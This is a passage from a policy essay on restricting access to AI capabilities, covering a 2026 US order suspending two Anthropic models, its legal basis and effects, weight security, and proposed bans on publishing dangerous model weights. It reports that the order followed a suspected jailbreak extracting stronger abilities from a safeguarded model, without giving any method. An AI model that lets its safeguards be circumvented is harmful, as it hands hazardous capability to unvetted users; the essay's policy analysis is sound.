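In June 2026, the US government went further and used export law to control access to finished models. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

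The reason was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards, and the government believed that somebody had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic said that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government's letter did not give outsiders the details they needed to judge.

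The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. There were about 100 of these organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity (Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

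The order stopped foreign states and criminals from using the two models through Anthropic, but it also stopped everybody else. To keep its American customers under such an order, a developer would have to establish each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to prepare for that burden. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, since the order's terms covered Anthropic's foreign engineers but not American criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking who customers are and why they need a hazardous capability, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user couldn't.

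The legal basis was uncertain too. Export rules cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but the weights stayed in the United States while customers used the models over the internet. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export in such a case. BIS itself had earlier advised that selling computing power to foreign customers was not an export. The White House similarly asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Altman accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

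An order like this also doesn't restrict other countries' models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. GLM-5.2 was weaker than those two, but GLM-5.3 followed in August. If the order had stayed in force, people abroad would probably have waited about 11 weeks from 12 June for an open model with some of the same abilities.

### Guarding and withholding the weights

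Access rules are useless if somebody steals the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to let as few employees as possible access the weights, and governments to help with background checks and warnings about hackers. They think these measures could stop terrorists, and employees who want to release a model on principle. They don't think the measures could stop the most capable states, because security strong enough to do that would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. States are also the most able to train their own version, so even perfect security against them would gain less time than security against a terrorist group.

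The most important rule for keeping a capability from weak actors is a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing any model as skilled as an expert virologist. This would hurt researchers, small companies and defenders who rely on open models, and it would give the largest developers power over everyone else.

It may also be too late for that line. OpenAI's o3 did better than expert virologists on a written test in 2025, and GLM-5.2 is probably at least as capable overall. A written test measures only part of what a virologist can do, so governments might reasonably set the line higher. They would still have to agree on a test, apply it before each release, and get China to enforce it on companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, and even a single violation could not be undone.

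Even a perfectly enforced ban on publication would not deny X to the small group forever, because the group could eventually train the model itself. The ban could turn a delay of months into one of several years, but only slower progress in methods or a limit on the group's own chips could extend the delay further.
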